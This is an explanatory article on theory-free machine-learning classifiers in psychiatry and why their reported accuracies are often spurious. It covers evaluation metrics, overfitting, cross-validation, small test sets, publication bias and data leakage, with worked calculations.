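# Blind data-driven modelling in psychiatry: classifiers fitted without a theory and the risk of spurious findings

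## What it means to model psychiatric data without a theory

Blind data-driven modelling means fitting a predictive model to data without assuming anything about the mechanism that produced them. In psychiatry, the data are usually brain scans, questionnaires, health records or recordings of speech, and the model predicts a diagnosis or an outcome such as recovery on a particular drug. Researchers have published accuracies high enough to suggest that a laboratory test for depression or schizophrenia was close, but many of those accuracies fell, sometimes to chance level, when researchers used larger samples or new patients.

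A typical study starts from a table in which each row is a person and each column is a measurement, such as the thickness of one patch of cortex, the answer to one question about sleep, or the number of words spoken per minute. Hundreds of columns are normal, and Hauser, Skvortsova and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Digital Mind* that an MRI scan alone yields tens of thousands of numbers per person. The last column records whether the person is a patient or a control. An algorithm then searches for a rule that predicts this diagnosis from the measurements. The researchers supply no theory of what the disorder is or which measurements should matter.

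Each measurement is a feature, and the diagnosis is the label. The learned rule is called a classifier because it assigns a person to a group. The simplest kind multiplies every feature by a weight chosen during learning, adds the results and outputs "patient" if the total exceeds a cut-off.

A classifier can appear very accurate on the people whose data were used to fit it and be useless for everyone else. Researchers therefore split the data, fitting the classifier on a training set and scoring it on a test set of people left out of the fitting.

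### Reading the score

Suppose the test set has 100 people in it, 20 with depression and 80 without, and the finished classifier sorts them like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Output "patient" | Output "control" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Controls | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Everyone | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients that the classifier labels correctly, 14/20 = 70%, and specificity is the same share for controls, 64/80 = 80%. Accuracy is the share for both groups combined, (14 + 64)/100 = 78%.

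A rule that labels everybody "control" is right about 80 people in 100, two points better than the classifier's 78%, but it identifies no patients. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, avoids this problem. The classifier scores (70 + 80)/2 = 75%, and the rule scores (0 + 100)/2 = 50%, which is chance for two groups whatever their sizes.

All of these figures depend on the cut-off. If the researchers lower it, the classifier might find 17 of the 20 patients, for a sensitivity of 85%, but also misclassify 32 of the 80 controls, which would reduce specificity to 60%. The area under the curve (AUC) doesn't depend on a single cut-off, because the curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible one. The AUC is also the probability that the model ranks a random patient above a random control. The test set contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. If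 the patient has the higher score in 1,312 of them, the AUC is 1,312/1,600 = 0.82. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

Hauser and colleagues report that models built on MRI data are usually more than 70% accurate for people outside the training data. They give AUCs from 0.58 to over 0.80 for models that extract information from clinicians' notes to predict outcomes such as readmission or suicide risk. An AUC of 0.58 is poor, because the model ranks the wrong person higher in 42 of every 100 pairs made up of one person with the outcome and one without.

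### Two kinds of model

Computational psychiatry, which applies mathematical models to mental illness, includes two approaches. Peggy Seriès, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Edinburgh, described them in an interview (McKenna, 2021, *Peggy Seriès*). The theory-driven approach, which Seriès mostly uses herself, builds models that formalise a hypothesis about how the brain learns, decides or perceives. The other uses machine learning "to try to 'blindly' detect patterns in psychiatric data", or to predict and classify, without assumptions about the underlying mechanism. She regards the two as complementary. Hauser and colleagues make the same distinction, using the terms "mechanism-driven" and "mechanism-agnostic".

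The practical difference lies in what a fitted number means. Take a theory-driven model of someone playing a game for small rewards. The model supposes that the player carries an expectation of what each option is worth and corrects it after every result:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (sensitivity × reward − old expectation)

Two players may both seem indifferent to winning for different reasons. The first has half the normal sensitivity to reward, so their expectation levels off at half the reward's value however long the game lasts. The second has normal sensitivity but a low learning rate, so their expectation slowly climbs to the reward's full value. With enough choices from each player, a researcher can estimate their reward sensitivity and learning rate and tell the two cases apart.

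Bennett, Silverstein and Niv (2019), in *The Two Cultures of Computational Psychiatry*, cite a result of this kind. Huys and colleagues found in 2013 that anhedonia, the loss of pleasure, was associated with blunted reward value across diagnoses, but not with the learning rate. Many neuroscientists think that dopamine carries the learning signal, so the finding counts against one dopamine explanation of depression. However, the inference is only as good as the equation it relies on, and Bennett and colleagues warn that the best-fitting model is only the best of those compared.

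In one example of modelling without a theory, Webb and colleagues predicted response to an antidepressant from demographic facts, symptom severity and performance on cognitive tasks. The predictions were good, but the study drew no conclusion about how any of these variables affects response, because it had no basis for one. In a model of this sort, the weight on symptom severity is whatever number gave the best predictions, and nobody assumes that it corresponds to anything in the patient.

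Bennett and colleagues take their "two cultures" from the statistician Leo Breiman. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) describes nature as a black box that turns input variables *x* into responses *y*. The "data modeling" culture assumes a model of what is inside the box, such as a linear regression, then estimates its parameters from the data and checks the fit. The "algorithmic modeling" culture treats the inside as unknown and looks for any function *f*(*x*) that predicts *y* accurately on new cases. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture, and thought this had done statistics a good deal of harm. If a model imitates nature poorly, conclusions drawn from the model's mechanism may not hold for nature.

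Breiman had come to this view as a consultant. In one job, for the US Environmental Protection Agency, he had to determine whether a chemical compound contained chlorine using only its mass spectrum (a record of the fragments the molecule breaks into). His team had 30,000 compounds of known structure, and used 25,000 to fit models and 5,000 to test them. They produced a decision tree, a branching series of yes–no questions, that was right 95% of the time both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. An earlier attempt to forecast Los Angeles ozone from more than 450 weather variables failed because the false alarm rate was too high.

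The chlorine project shows that prediction can work well under favourable conditions. A compound either contains chlorine or does not, and a chemist can check. The team also had tens of thousands of examples. The 1,500 questions available to the tree came from research into how chlorine appears in a mass spectrum, so the project was not strictly blind. Psychiatric researchers seldom have categories this clear and checkable or this many examples, and blind models are deliberately built without such prior research.

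Breiman preferred prediction to explanation, but Bennett and colleagues want both. They also point out that the two modelling cultures differ far more in aim than in tools. A deep neural network can be a biophysical model whose parts represent something in a malfunctioning circuit, or a classifier that outputs a diagnosis without its parts representing anything. Ordinary regression can serve either purpose too, so one can infer little about a study's aim from how sophisticated its algorithm is. The two approaches can also be combined, as when researchers estimate theory-driven parameters and then use them as features in a classifier. When Hauser and colleagues reviewed the field, it was still undetermined whether theory improves prediction.

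A blind model is "without a theory" only in the sense that it has no theory linking the features to the label. Ferrante, Redish and colleagues (2018), in *Computational psychiatry*, a report on a workshop at the US National Institute of Mental Health, observe that data collection is never "atheoretical". Somebody decided that the questionnaire should include questions about sleep and guilt, and somebody chose to scan the brain rather than, say, sample the gut. The label contains even more theory, since a committee decided what counts as depression.

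### Why psychiatry wanted prediction without mechanism

Diagnosing without a theory would seem odd in most of medicine, but psychiatry has had less choice. The American Psychiatric Association's handbook, the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), defines disorders by their symptoms and by how long and how severely people have them. The psychiatrist Jonathan Alpert explains in the association's podcast *Mental Health Pathfinders The Future of the DSM* that the manual has made no assumptions about underlying mechanisms since its third edition in the 1980s. Alpert is confident that validated biomarkers, biological measurements that help to diagnose or to choose a treatment, will come over time. In January 2026, however, the association still described candidates such as inflammatory markers in the blood as not validated for routine use, according to Becker's Behavioral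 Health's *APA explores biomarkers’ potential to reshape mental health diagnosis*.

Hospitals digitised their records, research consortia pooled their brain scans, and smartphones began to log where people went and how they slept. The resulting datasets were large and included diagnoses, but there was no agreed account of how the other variables led to them.

Martin Paulus, a psychiatrist at the Laureate Institute for Brain Research in Tulsa, turned this lack of a theory into a principle. His 2015 article in *JAMA Psychiatry* was titled "Pragmatism instead of mechanism", and a 2016 book chapter with two colleagues proposed risk prediction and "disposing of causality". *Pragmatic neuroscience for clinical psychiatry* (Steele and Paulus, 2019) makes the fullest case. It starts from the failure of neuroscience to change clinical practice, which had hardly moved in half a century even though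 decades of research had found many statistically significant differences between patients and controls.

Steele and Paulus trace part of the failure to the kind of question that researchers had been asking. One consortium pooled scans from 8,921 people, patients with depression and controls, and found that the hippocampus was smaller on average in the patients. Steele and Paulus accept the result as definitive and say that it is of no use for managing an individual patient. The reason is overlap, and the AUC makes it easy to see. If a measurement follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, and the averages differ by *d* standard deviations, then

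AUC = Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations gives an AUC of about 0.56. A bigger study can establish that difference beyond all doubt, and the AUC will still be 0.56.

The mathematical appeal of this approach is that many measurements that are useless alone can be useful in combination. Suppose there are 25 measurements, each with a difference of 0.2 and each independent of the rest within both groups. The best weighted sum of the 25 separates the groups by √25 × 0.2 = 1 standard deviation, and the AUC rises to 0.76. Real measurements overlap, so the gain is usually smaller. This calculation also uses the best possible weights, which researchers have to estimate from their sample.

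On the pragmatic view, a doctor can use a good estimate of whether a drug will work without knowing why it works. Steele and Paulus imagine telling a patient that, according to her test, she has a 90% chance of being free of symptoms in six weeks on a particular antidepressant. Doctors elsewhere in medicine already use similar calculators to estimate a person's risk of a vascular event or cancer. Such a tool does not require psychiatrists to agree on how to classify disorders or to know what causes them. Researchers can check its predictions against what happens to patients, and improve it if it does badly. This seems to me common sense, and it is the strongest argument for blind modelling.

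[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "This is the strongest argument for blind modelling."]

In 2019, Steele and Paulus cited studies that had separated patients with depression from controls with accuracies of about 90% and 85% using scans of brain structure, and 97% using scans of brain activity. They also cited a 2016 study by Chekroud and colleagues, which used questionnaires to predict remission on the antidepressant citalopram with 60% accuracy. The models were therefore much better at diagnosis, which a psychiatrist can already make by interview, than at predicting remission, which clinicians could not do. Seriès, who calls the citalopram study seminal, told McKenna that it predicted response "somewhat significantly above chance". *Restoring the missing person to personalized medicine and precision psychiatry* (2023) described the success of the pragmatic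 approach to prognosis as limited.

Paulus has since moved partway back towards mechanism. In *Responsible and innovative AI for mental health care*, Paulus, Torous and colleagues (2026) call prediction "necessary but insufficient" and ask for causal, mechanistic models to guide the choice of treatment. A model may correctly predict that a patient will recover on drug A, but if the same patient would have recovered on drug B, or on nothing, the prediction gives the doctor no reason to prescribe A. Choosing a treatment requires an estimate of what would happen under each option, which correlations alone do not provide.

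All of this assumes that the accuracy is real in the first place. A good score can be spurious, or real and of little use, for any of these reasons:

- A classifier fitted to too few people learns the accidents of that sample, which is overfitting.
- Information about the test people reaches the model before anyone scores it, which is leakage.
- A confounder, such as age or the make of scanner, separates the groups in place of the disorder.
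- Clinicians disagree about the diagnosis that serves as the label, or the features carry too little signal to predict it.
- A clustering algorithm returns subgroups of a disorder whether or not any exist.
- The model works in the clinic where researchers built it and fails in the next one.
- The outcome is so rare that most of the people the model flags never have it.
- Readers mistake the fitted weights for causes.

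## How a classifier is fitted, and how small samples flatter it

Suppose a team has scanned 50 people with depression and 50 without, and has taken 1,000 measurements from each scan. Some measurements are in millimetres and others in cubic centimetres, so the team first puts them on a common scale. For each feature, it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The team calculates the mean and standard deviation from the training set and uses the same values to scale the test set.

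Many teams then discard most of the features. A simple method ranks them by how much each differs between the two groups and keeps the highest-ranked. Varoquaux, Raamana and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing and tuning brain decoders*, kept the strongest 20% of voxels, the small cubes that make up a brain image. They ranked the voxels on the training set alone, because including the people in the test set would leak their labels into the model.

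A common choice of classifier is logistic regression. It gives person *i* a score, which is a weighted sum of that person's *m* features plus a constant *b*, and converts the score to a probability π of being a patient:

score_i = b + w₁x_i1 + w₂x_i2 + … + w_m x_im

π_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−score_i))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 2 gives 88%. To fit the model, an algorithm searches for the weights that minimise the average loss over the *n* people in the training set, where *y* is 1 for a patient and 0 for a control:

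L = −(1/n) Σ [y_i log π_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − π_i)]

The loss is large when the model is confident and wrong. If the model gives a patient's true class a probability of 0.9, that patient adds 0.1 to the sum, compared with 4.6 if the probability is 0.01.

### More features than people

With 1,000 features and 100 people, this procedure fails for a geometric reason. When three people are plotted by two features, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other two, unless all three points lie on one line. Some rule therefore fits every possible assignment of diagnoses. With four people, a straight line can't always separate patients from controls, for instance if the two patients sit at opposite corners of a square and the two controls at the other corners. But if a third feature is added, a flat surface can divide the four points in any way, provided they don't all lie in one plane.

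With *m* features, a classifier can fit any labels for *m* + 1 people, unless the data happen to line up. The team with 100 people needs only 99 features, and it has 1,000. It could replace the diagnoses with coin tosses and still find weights that match all 100 labels. Varoquaux and colleagues mention a cruder way to make no mistakes on familiar images, by storing them all with their labels and looking up the answer. Neither rule helps to classify a 101st person. Because of this problem, called overfitting, accuracy on the training set is poor evidence of how well a classifier will work on new people.

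The usual remedy is to add a penalty for large weights. The elastic net combines two of them:

minimise L + λ [ α Σ|w_j| + ((1 − α)/2) Σ w_j² ]

The number λ sets the strength of the whole penalty, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the mix of its two parts. When λ is zero, no penalty limits overfitting. As λ rises, a weight must improve the fit more to offset the penalty it adds. Chance associations in a sample are numerous but mostly weak, so the penalty shrinks many of their weights or sets them to zero.

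The ℓ1 or lasso penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values, grows at the same rate however small a weight is. If raising a feature's weight from zero in either direction improves the fit more slowly than the penalty grows, the best weight is exactly zero and the feature drops out of the model. The ℓ2 or ridge penalty, the sum of the squared weights, changes less and less as a weight approaches zero, so it shrinks weights without eliminating them.

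The lasso and ridge penalties also treat duplicated information differently. If two identical features need a combined weight of 1, the lasso penalty, which sums absolute values, is the same whether one feature gets all the weight or each gets half. The ridge penalty, which sums squares, is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so it spreads the weight evenly. Neighbouring voxels are nearly duplicates, and Varoquaux and colleagues warn that the lasso picks a few of them somewhat at random. The elastic net combines both penalties, so it can drop useless features while keeping groups of related ones.

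How much a penalty helps depends on how strong the real signals are. Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, simulated datasets in which they knew which features were useful. In one set, 10 features each had a correlation of 0.20 with the outcome and 90 were noise. With 400 training cases, the elastic net reached 79% of the best possible performance, against 60% for logistic regression without a penalty. In a harder set, 50 features each had a correlation of only 0.05 and 450 were noise. Even with 1,600 training cases, the elastic net reached 41% and plain logistic regression 31%. When the simulation had 150 noise features instead of 450, both methods reached 57%. A penalty can't reliably distinguish a weak real feature from a spurious one, so leaving out useless measurements may help more than using a more sophisticated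 algorithm.

Hieronymus and colleagues found the same thing with real patients. They predicted remission in schizophrenia trials from 33 features, mostly symptom ratings, using between 1,032 and 1,414 training cases. When they added columns of simulated noise, average balanced accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.54 for the elastic net, and from 0.61 to 0.53 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

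The linear support vector machine (SVM) is the other standard classifier in brain imaging. It also minimises a loss plus a penalty, normally the ridge penalty, but its loss is zero for anyone far enough on the correct side of the boundary, so only people near the boundary or on the wrong side of it affect its position. If many boundaries separate the training set perfectly, a weak penalty selects the one with the widest gap between the groups. The setting *C* controls the penalty's strength, and a smaller *C* means a stronger penalty.

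### Tuning and cross-validation

Researchers choose λ, α or *C* by trying several values and comparing how well the resulting models perform on people whose data were not used in the fitting. They cannot use the training loss to choose, because it is always lowest with no penalty.

With only 100 people, permanently setting some aside for testing leaves fewer to fit the model. Cross-validation lets the team use everyone for both. In the five-fold version, the team divides them at random into five groups of 20. It fits the model on 80 people, tests it on the other 20, repeats this until each group has been the test set once, and averages the five scores. Leave-one-out cross-validation instead fits 100 models on 99 people each and tests each model on the one person left out. Varoquaux and colleagues found this popular method unstable and recommended leaving out about 20% of the data in many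 repeated random splits.

A problem arises if the team uses the same scores for tuning and for its final result. Suppose it tries 20 values of λ and reports the best of the 20 cross-validated accuracies. The winner probably owes some of its lead to luck, so the reported figure is too high. Nested cross-validation separates the two jobs:

1. Set aside 20 of the 100 people.
2. Run five-fold cross-validation on the remaining 80 for each of the 20 values of λ.
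3. Refit the model on all 80 with the best value.
4. Score it on the 20 people set aside.
5. Repeat with a different 20 until everyone has had a turn, and average the five scores.

Nested cross-validation with 20 settings and five folds at each level takes 5 × (20 × 5 + 1) = 505 fits, which is quick for a linear model. The team also has to redo the scaling and feature selection for each fit. Tuning may not improve the classifier. Varoquaux and colleagues found that, for models with a ridge penalty, it generally predicted no better than the default of *C* = 1. The main benefit of nesting is that the score is no longer inflated by picking the setting that happened to do best.

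### The luck of a small test set

Overfitting makes a classifier less accurate on new people, while a small test set makes the estimate of its accuracy imprecise. Both problems appear in *Distinct patterns of default mode network functional connectivity*, which describes a model for telling bipolar disorder from depression in adolescents. The AUC fell from 0.955 for the 58 people in the training set to 0.734 for the 24 in the test set, which is a sign of overfitting. The lower figure is also very uncertain because it comes from 13 patients with bipolar disorder and 11 with depression. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.53 (nearly useless) to about 0.94 (excellent).

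For accuracy, the size of this error is easy to derive. Suppose a finished classifier is right about a proportion *p* of all the people it might be used on. Give each test person a 1 if the classifier is right and a 0 if it is wrong. The average of these numbers is *p* in the long run, and so is the average of their squares, since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0. The variance for one person is therefore p − p², or p(1 − p). Variances of independent people add, so the number of correct answers among *n* people has variance np(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by *n*, which divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of what remains:

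standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a classifier's true accuracy is 61%, the standard error of its measured accuracy on 20 test people is √(0.61 × 0.39/20) = 0.109, or 10.9 percentage points. With 100 people it is 4.9 points. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true accuracy, so this classifier will usually score between 40% and 82% on 20 people, and between 51% and 71% on 100. Its chance of scoring at least 70% is 28% with 20 people and about 4% with 100.

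The formula includes neither the number of features nor the size of the training set. A classifier trained on a million people would have the same standard error if a team tested it on 20 people.

Cross-validation errors are usually larger than the formula predicts. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, compared cross-validated accuracies with accuracies on large independent test sets, using simulations and real brain images. The table shows the resulting rule-of-thumb error bars alongside the formula's error bars for a true accuracy of 75%. In both columns, about one score in ten falls outside the range.

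| People in the dataset | Error from the formula | Typical error in cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±13 points | ±15 points |
| 100 | ±7 points | ±10 points |
| 300 | ±4 points | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | ±2 points | ±3 points |

The formula assumes one fixed classifier and independent observations. In cross-validation, the classifier varies with the sample, and brain scans are often correlated, for example when several come from the same person. Researchers can easily underestimate the error, because the obvious way to estimate it is to measure how much the score varies from fold to fold. The folds share most of their training data, so this method gives error bars that are too narrow. In Varoquaux's simulations, they were at best 0.7 times the proper width.

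Varoquaux also looked at a public contest to diagnose schizophrenia from MRI scans. The organisers scored every entry on two test sets, one of 30 people and one of 28. An entry's two scores often differed widely, by up to about 15 points in either direction. Test sets of about this size were not unusual in the field. Across 642 brain-imaging studies, the median sample size was 89, including both training and testing data.

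### Depression in 1,868 brain scans

In 2018 a laboratory in Münster, Germany, ran the Predictive Analytics Competition on a much larger scale. It gave participants 1,792 structural brain scans, which show anatomy rather than activity. Each was labelled depression or control, and the laboratory held back the labels of another 448 scans. *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* (Flint, Cearns and colleagues, 2021) reports that 49 teams with about 170 members took part. Accuracy on those 448 scans ranged from 60% to 65%.

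The winning entry had a balanced accuracy of 65% and identified only 53% of the patients. The fifth-placed entry had a balanced accuracy of 63%. The standard error of a balanced accuracy on this test set is about 2 points, so a different sample of test people could easily have changed the order of the leading teams. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap between these results and those of smaller studies of the same question, which had reported 80% or more. Those earlier results include the figures of about 85% and 90% that Steele and Paulus cited in support of pragmatic prediction.

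Flint and colleagues used the competition's data to find out how such a gap could arise. They took 934 patients and 934 controls, with 58,255 voxels per scan, and trained a linear SVM with the default penalty. On the full dataset its accuracy was 61%. They then drew thousands of small samples from the same people, as if each were a separate study, in three experiments:

- They drew between 4 and 150 people and used leave-one-out cross-validation, so that the same small sample served for training and testing.
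- They trained on between 4 and 150 people but always tested on 300.
- They trained one classifier on 1,254 people, kept it fixed, and tested it on between 4 and 150 others.

They drew 1,000 samples at every size. They also did the same with a dummy classifier, which ignored the scans and guessed according to the proportion of patients in the training set. Its true accuracy was exactly 50%. The table below shows the results for samples of 20 and 100, and its last row shows the dummy in the experiment that varied the test set.

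| Experiment | Range with 20 people | Above 70% | Range with 100 people | Above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 10–95% | 13% of samples | 35–81% | 2% of samples |
| Only the training set varies | 32–69% | none | 51–70% | none |
| Only the test set varies | 35–95% | 30% of samples | 51–79% | 13% of samples |
| Dummy, only the test set varies | 15–85% | 2% of samples | 39–63% | none |

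The article describes these shares as accuracies of 70% or higher, but the supplementary figures are consistent with counting only scores strictly above each threshold. For example, at the 50% threshold, the figure for the dummy classifier on test sets of 20 is 42%. Guessing by coin toss has a 41% chance of getting more than half of 20 cases right, and a 59% chance of getting at least half right.

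The leave-one-out row comes closest to what a small laboratory would do. With 20 people, the same kind of data and the same algorithm produced accuracies from 10% to 95%. The standard deviation was 15 points, more than the 10.9 points given by the formula, as expected when the classifier changes with every sample.

When Flint and colleagues shrank only the training set, the misleadingly high scores disappeared. Some classifiers trained on 20 people learned the wrong rule and performed badly, but with 300 people in the test set, none scored well by chance. Average accuracy rose from 59% with 20 training people to 64% with 100. When they shrank only the test set, scores of up to 95% returned, although the classifier was the same each time. The dummy classifier, which did not use the scans, reached 85% on one set of 20 people.

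High scores were more common with the fixed classifier than with leave-one-out, 30% against 13% for samples of 20. The fixed classifier was trained on 1,254 people and was more accurate, so the gap does not mean that leave-one-out is the safer method. In the supplementary tables, the fixed classifier averaged about 66% across the small test sets, while the leave-one-out models averaged 56% with 20 people. The article's text gives the fixed classifier's overall accuracy as 61%, perhaps because that estimate came from a different test group. A 5-point difference between two groups of about 300 would not be surprising.

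Flint and colleagues had used a basic method with far more features than people, which might have explained their result. They therefore repeated the test-set experiment with 48 other combinations of feature selection, dimension reduction and classifier, and found the same pattern. They conclude that a small training set is no reason to discard a model, provided it is tested on a large sample. That conclusion may hold only for simple models and weak signals like these.

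### From symmetrical error to an inflated literature

Published scores from small studies are too high on average because researchers and journals prefer good results. Chance lowers scores as often as it raises them, so the errors should average out if all results were reported.

Suppose 1,000 teams each test a classifier with a true accuracy of 61% on 20 people, and only scores of at least 70% are published. About 280 teams reach that score, and their average published accuracy is 74%. If each team tests 100 people instead, only about 40 reach it, with an average between 71% and 72%. Suppose also that studies with 1,000 test people are published whatever the result, because they cost too much to abandon. Their average is 61%. Published accuracy would therefore fall as samples grew, even though every team had an equally good classifier.

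Selection can also happen inside a single study. Varoquaux took brain recordings of one person looking at faces and places, and swapped the labels in every second session so that no method should beat 50% accuracy. Almost 50 standard combinations of classifier and preprocessing scored between 44% and 52% on all 12 sessions. On only four sessions, some combinations reached 71%. A researcher who tried them all on four sessions and kept the best would have a publishable result even though there was no real effect to find.

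In published studies, accuracy does tend to fall as samples grow. Flint and colleagues cite an analysis by Neuhaus and Popescu that found correlations between sample size and balanced accuracy of −0.34 for schizophrenia, −0.32 for depression and −0.43 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In autism, *A Framework for Comparison and Interpretation of Machine Learning Classifiers* contrasts a study of 80 people that reported 79% accuracy with a similar study of 964 people that reported 60%.

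Schnack and Kahn (2016), in *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders*, found that accuracy for schizophrenia dropped from about 90% in studies with fewer than about 60 people per group to 70% or less in larger ones. They attributed the drop to differences between the patients in small and large studies. A small study can recruit people who resemble one another, and a classifier may really work well for that narrow group. A large study has to accept more varied patients, who may have no single pattern in common. Publication bias is another possible explanation for the drop.

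The experiments by Flint and colleagues are evidence that the choice of patients doesn't fully explain the published decline. Their small samples were random draws from one population, so they were not selected to be more uniform than the large ones, yet very high scores still appeared. Chance is therefore enough to produce such scores, but the experiments can't show how much of the published decline is due to chance and how much to the choice of patients.

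Other reviews suggest that sample size explains only part of the variation. *Deep learning applications for the classification of psychiatric disorders using neuroimaging data* found a correlation of −0.32 across all disorders, but 0.02 for schizophrenia alone. *Magnetic resonance imaging–based machine learning classification of schizophrenia spectrum disorders* found signs of publication bias, but sample size accounted for only about 7% of the differences between studies.

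*Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, a recent neurology review, found that the correlation was −0.22 across 209 studies. It was −0.38 among studies that relied on internal cross-validation and about zero among those that used a single held-out test set. If chance variation in small test sets were the only cause, the studies with a single test set should show the decline too. Some of the decline may therefore come from mistakes in cross-validation, or from researchers rerunning it until the score looks good.

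### Sample sizes in recent work

These warnings are several years old, but small studies remain common. *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, a recent review, found that most studies had fewer than 100 participants. Another review, *Structural and Functional Neuroimaging Biomarkers as Predictors of Psychosis Conversion*, covers studies of models that predict which high-risk people will develop psychosis. These studies reported accuracies of 80–91% from samples of 19 to 274 high-risk people, often with more than 100 features per person. Only one study had tested its model on an independent group.

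Published averages also remain high. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* cites a meta-analysis of 176 studies that put the accuracy of classifying depression from biological and neuropsychological markers at 82.5%. The studies used many kinds of data, so this average is not directly comparable with the 60–65% from the competition, but selective publication would produce a gap in this direction. In a neighbouring field, *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (2026) examined 451 published AUCs and found almost none below 0.70. Selective publication would explain this too, although the review notes that differences in task difficulty could contribute.

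The problem also affects studies that only compare group averages. Ebadi, Kaderi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry*, pooled scalp recordings of brain activity from 2,874 children and adolescents and drew repeated subsamples. With 30 people per group, a typical size for such studies, autistic participants could appear to have more alpha-wave activity than controls, less, or about the same, although in the full dataset they had less. The differences that persisted in large samples were all small, so each one gives a classifier little help in telling the groups apart.

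Some recent papers do report how uncertain their scores are, and the intervals are sobering. *Beyond Anatomy* (2026) considers an autism classifier with a headline accuracy of 95% on 60 test people, or 57 correct answers. The simple standard error works badly this close to 100%, and would give an upper limit above 100%. The paper uses the Wilson interval instead, where *p* is the observed accuracy and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

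[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

This gives a range from 86.3% to 98.3%, which is still optimistic because the calculation assumes a fixed classifier and ignores any selection among models.

According to *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), a classification study typically needs about 250 test cases for a confidence interval 10 percentage points wide. The standard error formula gives about the same number if the true accuracy is about 80%. A weak classifier with 61% accuracy requires about 370 people for the same precision, several times the total sample in most of the ADHD studies.

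Researchers who can't recruit that many can still get more out of the people they have. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, studied what happens when a team repeats its random splits *K* times and averages the scores. The variance of the average is

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K)τ

where σ² is the variance of the score from one split and τ is the covariance between the scores from two splits. On medical images and text, 20 splits could reduce the error as much as making a single test set about 11 times larger, a bigger gain than earlier theory had suggested. More splits make the first term vanish, but the total never falls below τ, because every split reuses the same people.

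Larger training sets have brought only modest gains so far. In the schizophrenia trials, Hieronymus and colleagues combined five algorithms and increased the training set from 384 to 4,384 cases. Average balanced accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.63 on held-back patients from the same trials, and from 0.63 to 0.68 on patients from three other trials. These accuracies are better than chance and, with samples this large, unlikely to be flukes, but they are far below the 80% and 90% that small studies had led psychiatrists to expect.

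## Leakage: when the test is not a test

A large test set protects against luck but not against leakage, in which information about the people in the test set reaches the model before it is scored. Unlike luck, leakage mostly raises scores, so its effect doesn't cancel out across studies.

Leakage is common. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, cite a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that found leakage in 329 papers across 17 fields. Kapoor and Narayanan sorted the errors into eight types, including duplicated data, test sets that overlap with the training set, and features that the model should not have had. Rosenblatt and colleagues also cite a review of brain-imaging research, which found that 10 of 57 studies may have leaked information by reducing the number of features before splitting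 the data.

Some of these errors barely change the score, but others can make a useless model look excellent. The worst errors let the model use the diagnoses of people in the test set, or include those people in the training set.

### Selecting features from pure noise

One of the most damaging mistakes is to choose features using everybody's diagnosis before splitting the data. The effect is easy to calculate when the features are pure noise. Imagine a study of 20 "patients" and 20 "controls" in which each person's features are 10,000 random numbers. Because these numbers are unrelated to the labels, no classifier can be more than 50% accurate on average when tested on new people.

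In a sample of *n* people, the correlation between two unrelated variables varies around zero with a standard deviation of

1/√(n − 1)

which is 0.16 for 40 people. Most of the features therefore correlate only weakly with the diagnosis. However, about one in 10,000 will have a correlation stronger than 0.58, positive or negative, so the strongest in the table is typically about 0.6. The ten strongest are all about 0.5 or more.

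Suppose the team keeps those ten. Their average correlation is about 0.53, so patients and controls in this sample differ by about 1.2 standard deviations on each. The features are independent, so adding them up (after flipping the sign of any that are lower in patients) separates the groups by √10 × 1.2 = 3.8 standard deviations. A cut-off halfway between the two averages is 1.9 standard deviations from each, which puts about 97% of people on the correct side.

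Cross-validation fails to expose this overfitting because the team used all 40 people's diagnoses to choose the ten features. In each of five folds, the team fits the classifier on 32 people and tests it on the other eight. On average, the groups differ on those features as much among the eight as among the 32, so the cross-validated accuracy stays well above 90%.

The remedy is to choose ten features afresh in each fold, using only the 32 training people. The chosen features will look even better in training, because chance correlations are larger in smaller samples. But the eight held-out people played no part in the choice and their values are random numbers, so their groups do not differ on average and the expected accuracy returns to 50%. A single run has a standard error of about 8 points, so it could easily score 42% or 58%.

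A team can check its own code for this leak by shuffling the diagnoses and repeating the whole analysis many times. Without a leak, the scores should average 50%. The team has to shuffle before selecting features. If it selects features with the real diagnoses and shuffles afterwards, the features no longer match the labels, and the score drops to 50% even though the leak is still there.

Real measurements are rarely pure noise, so leakage usually adds to a genuine signal. Shim, Lee and Hwang (2021) measured this effect in *Inflated prediction accuracy of neuropsychiatric biomarkers caused by data leakage*, using electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Their data had 5,940 features per person for 58 people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 58 controls.

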